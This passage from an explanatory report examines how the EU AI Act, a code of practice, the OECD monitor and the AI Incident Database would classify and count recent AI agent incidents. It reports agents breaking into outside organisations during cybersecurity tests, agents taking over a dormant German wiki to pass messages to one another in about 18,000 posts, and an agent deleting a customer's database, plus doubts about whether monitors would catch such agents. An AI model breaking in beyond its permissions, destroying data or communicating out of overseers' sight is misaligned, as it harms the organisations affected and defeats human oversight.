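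The RubyGems incident does not obviously meet any of these conditions. Even if a code registry is critical infrastructure, the freeze on new accounts ended after four days, so it was not irreversible. If the agents stole working keys, there might have been serious harm to property, but nobody has established that they did. The definition also refers to an AI *system*, while the duty to report falls on the provider of a *model*. In an internal test the same company is responsible for both, but in the Replit case the model's developer would have had to learn of the incident from Replit or its customer.

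OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires providers to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The deadline for a cybersecurity breach is five days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The provider must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code's cybersecurity breach category gives a better reason to report the RubyGems incident than the Act's definition does.

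Neither text deals well with an agent that misbehaves without doing measurable harm. For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report of this case, but Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI has since said that it used to treat such misbehaviour mainly as a research question and that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing it.

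Researchers and journalists usually take incident totals from public databases with wider definitions. The OECD runs a monitor that finds cases in news reports. It defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and its categories of harm are much like those in the Act. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with volunteers, accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. Its editors group all news reports about one event under one incident.

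The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to five events.

| Event | Serious incident under the AI Act | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Probably | Incident | Yes |
| RubyGems attack | Unclear | Incident | Yes |
| Takeover of the German wiki | Unclear | Incident or hazard | Probably |
| Replit's deletion | Probably not, as the data came back | Incident | Yes |
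| OpenAI's postponed release of an open model in 2025 | No | Hazard | No |

The first answer matches the conclusion of Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the Act required a report on Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents. The OECD's monitor includes the last event because the model "could plausibly lead to harms" such as misuse and disinformation, according to the entry *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI had postponed the release to do more safety testing. A company can therefore add to the count of hazards by being careful, so a total that combines incidents with hazards is a poor measure of harm.

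Anyone compiling an incident database also has to decide where one incident ends and another begins. The summer's cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could count as three incidents, one for each developer. Counting the outside organisations that agents entered gives at least eight: Hugging Face, the Modal customer, and three each for Google and Anthropic. The Hugging Face case alone could be counted as one test, about 1,200 agents or 17,600 actions. Any of these counts can be right for some purpose, but a graph that switches between them from year to year will show a false trend.

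### What a few disclosures can't show

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies involved, but outside researchers found the RubyGems and wiki incidents because the agents had left traces on public websites. Agents that entered a private system would leave nothing for them to find. Willison notes that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its agents' role before the researchers published. Either the company still couldn't find an old attack in its own records, or it knew and said nothing. The first possibility is arguably more worrying, because other developers may have the same problem without knowing it.

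The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was unusually thorough. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But it redacted parts of their report, and METR (2026) explains that the investigation did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report. One of those claims, that OpenAI's current monitors would have caught the agents in time, deserves caution. OpenAI studied the incident closely and improved its monitoring afterwards, so it was testing the monitors on a case it already understood. They could perform worse on an unfamiliar case.

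The disclosures also do not support a ranking of developers. Google's and Anthropic's models each entered three outside organisations and OpenAI's entered two in July, but the companies have not published how many comparable tests they ran, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of incidents per test.

The same gap prevents a comparison between testing and ordinary use. Most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests. These tests may be especially dangerous, because they involve capable models, reduced safeguards and tasks that reward hacking. But the pattern may also reflect where developers looked, since after July they had a strong reason to search the records of these tests. In ordinary use, Replit's accident became public because the customer posted about it online. Another customer might have restored the database without reporting the accident.
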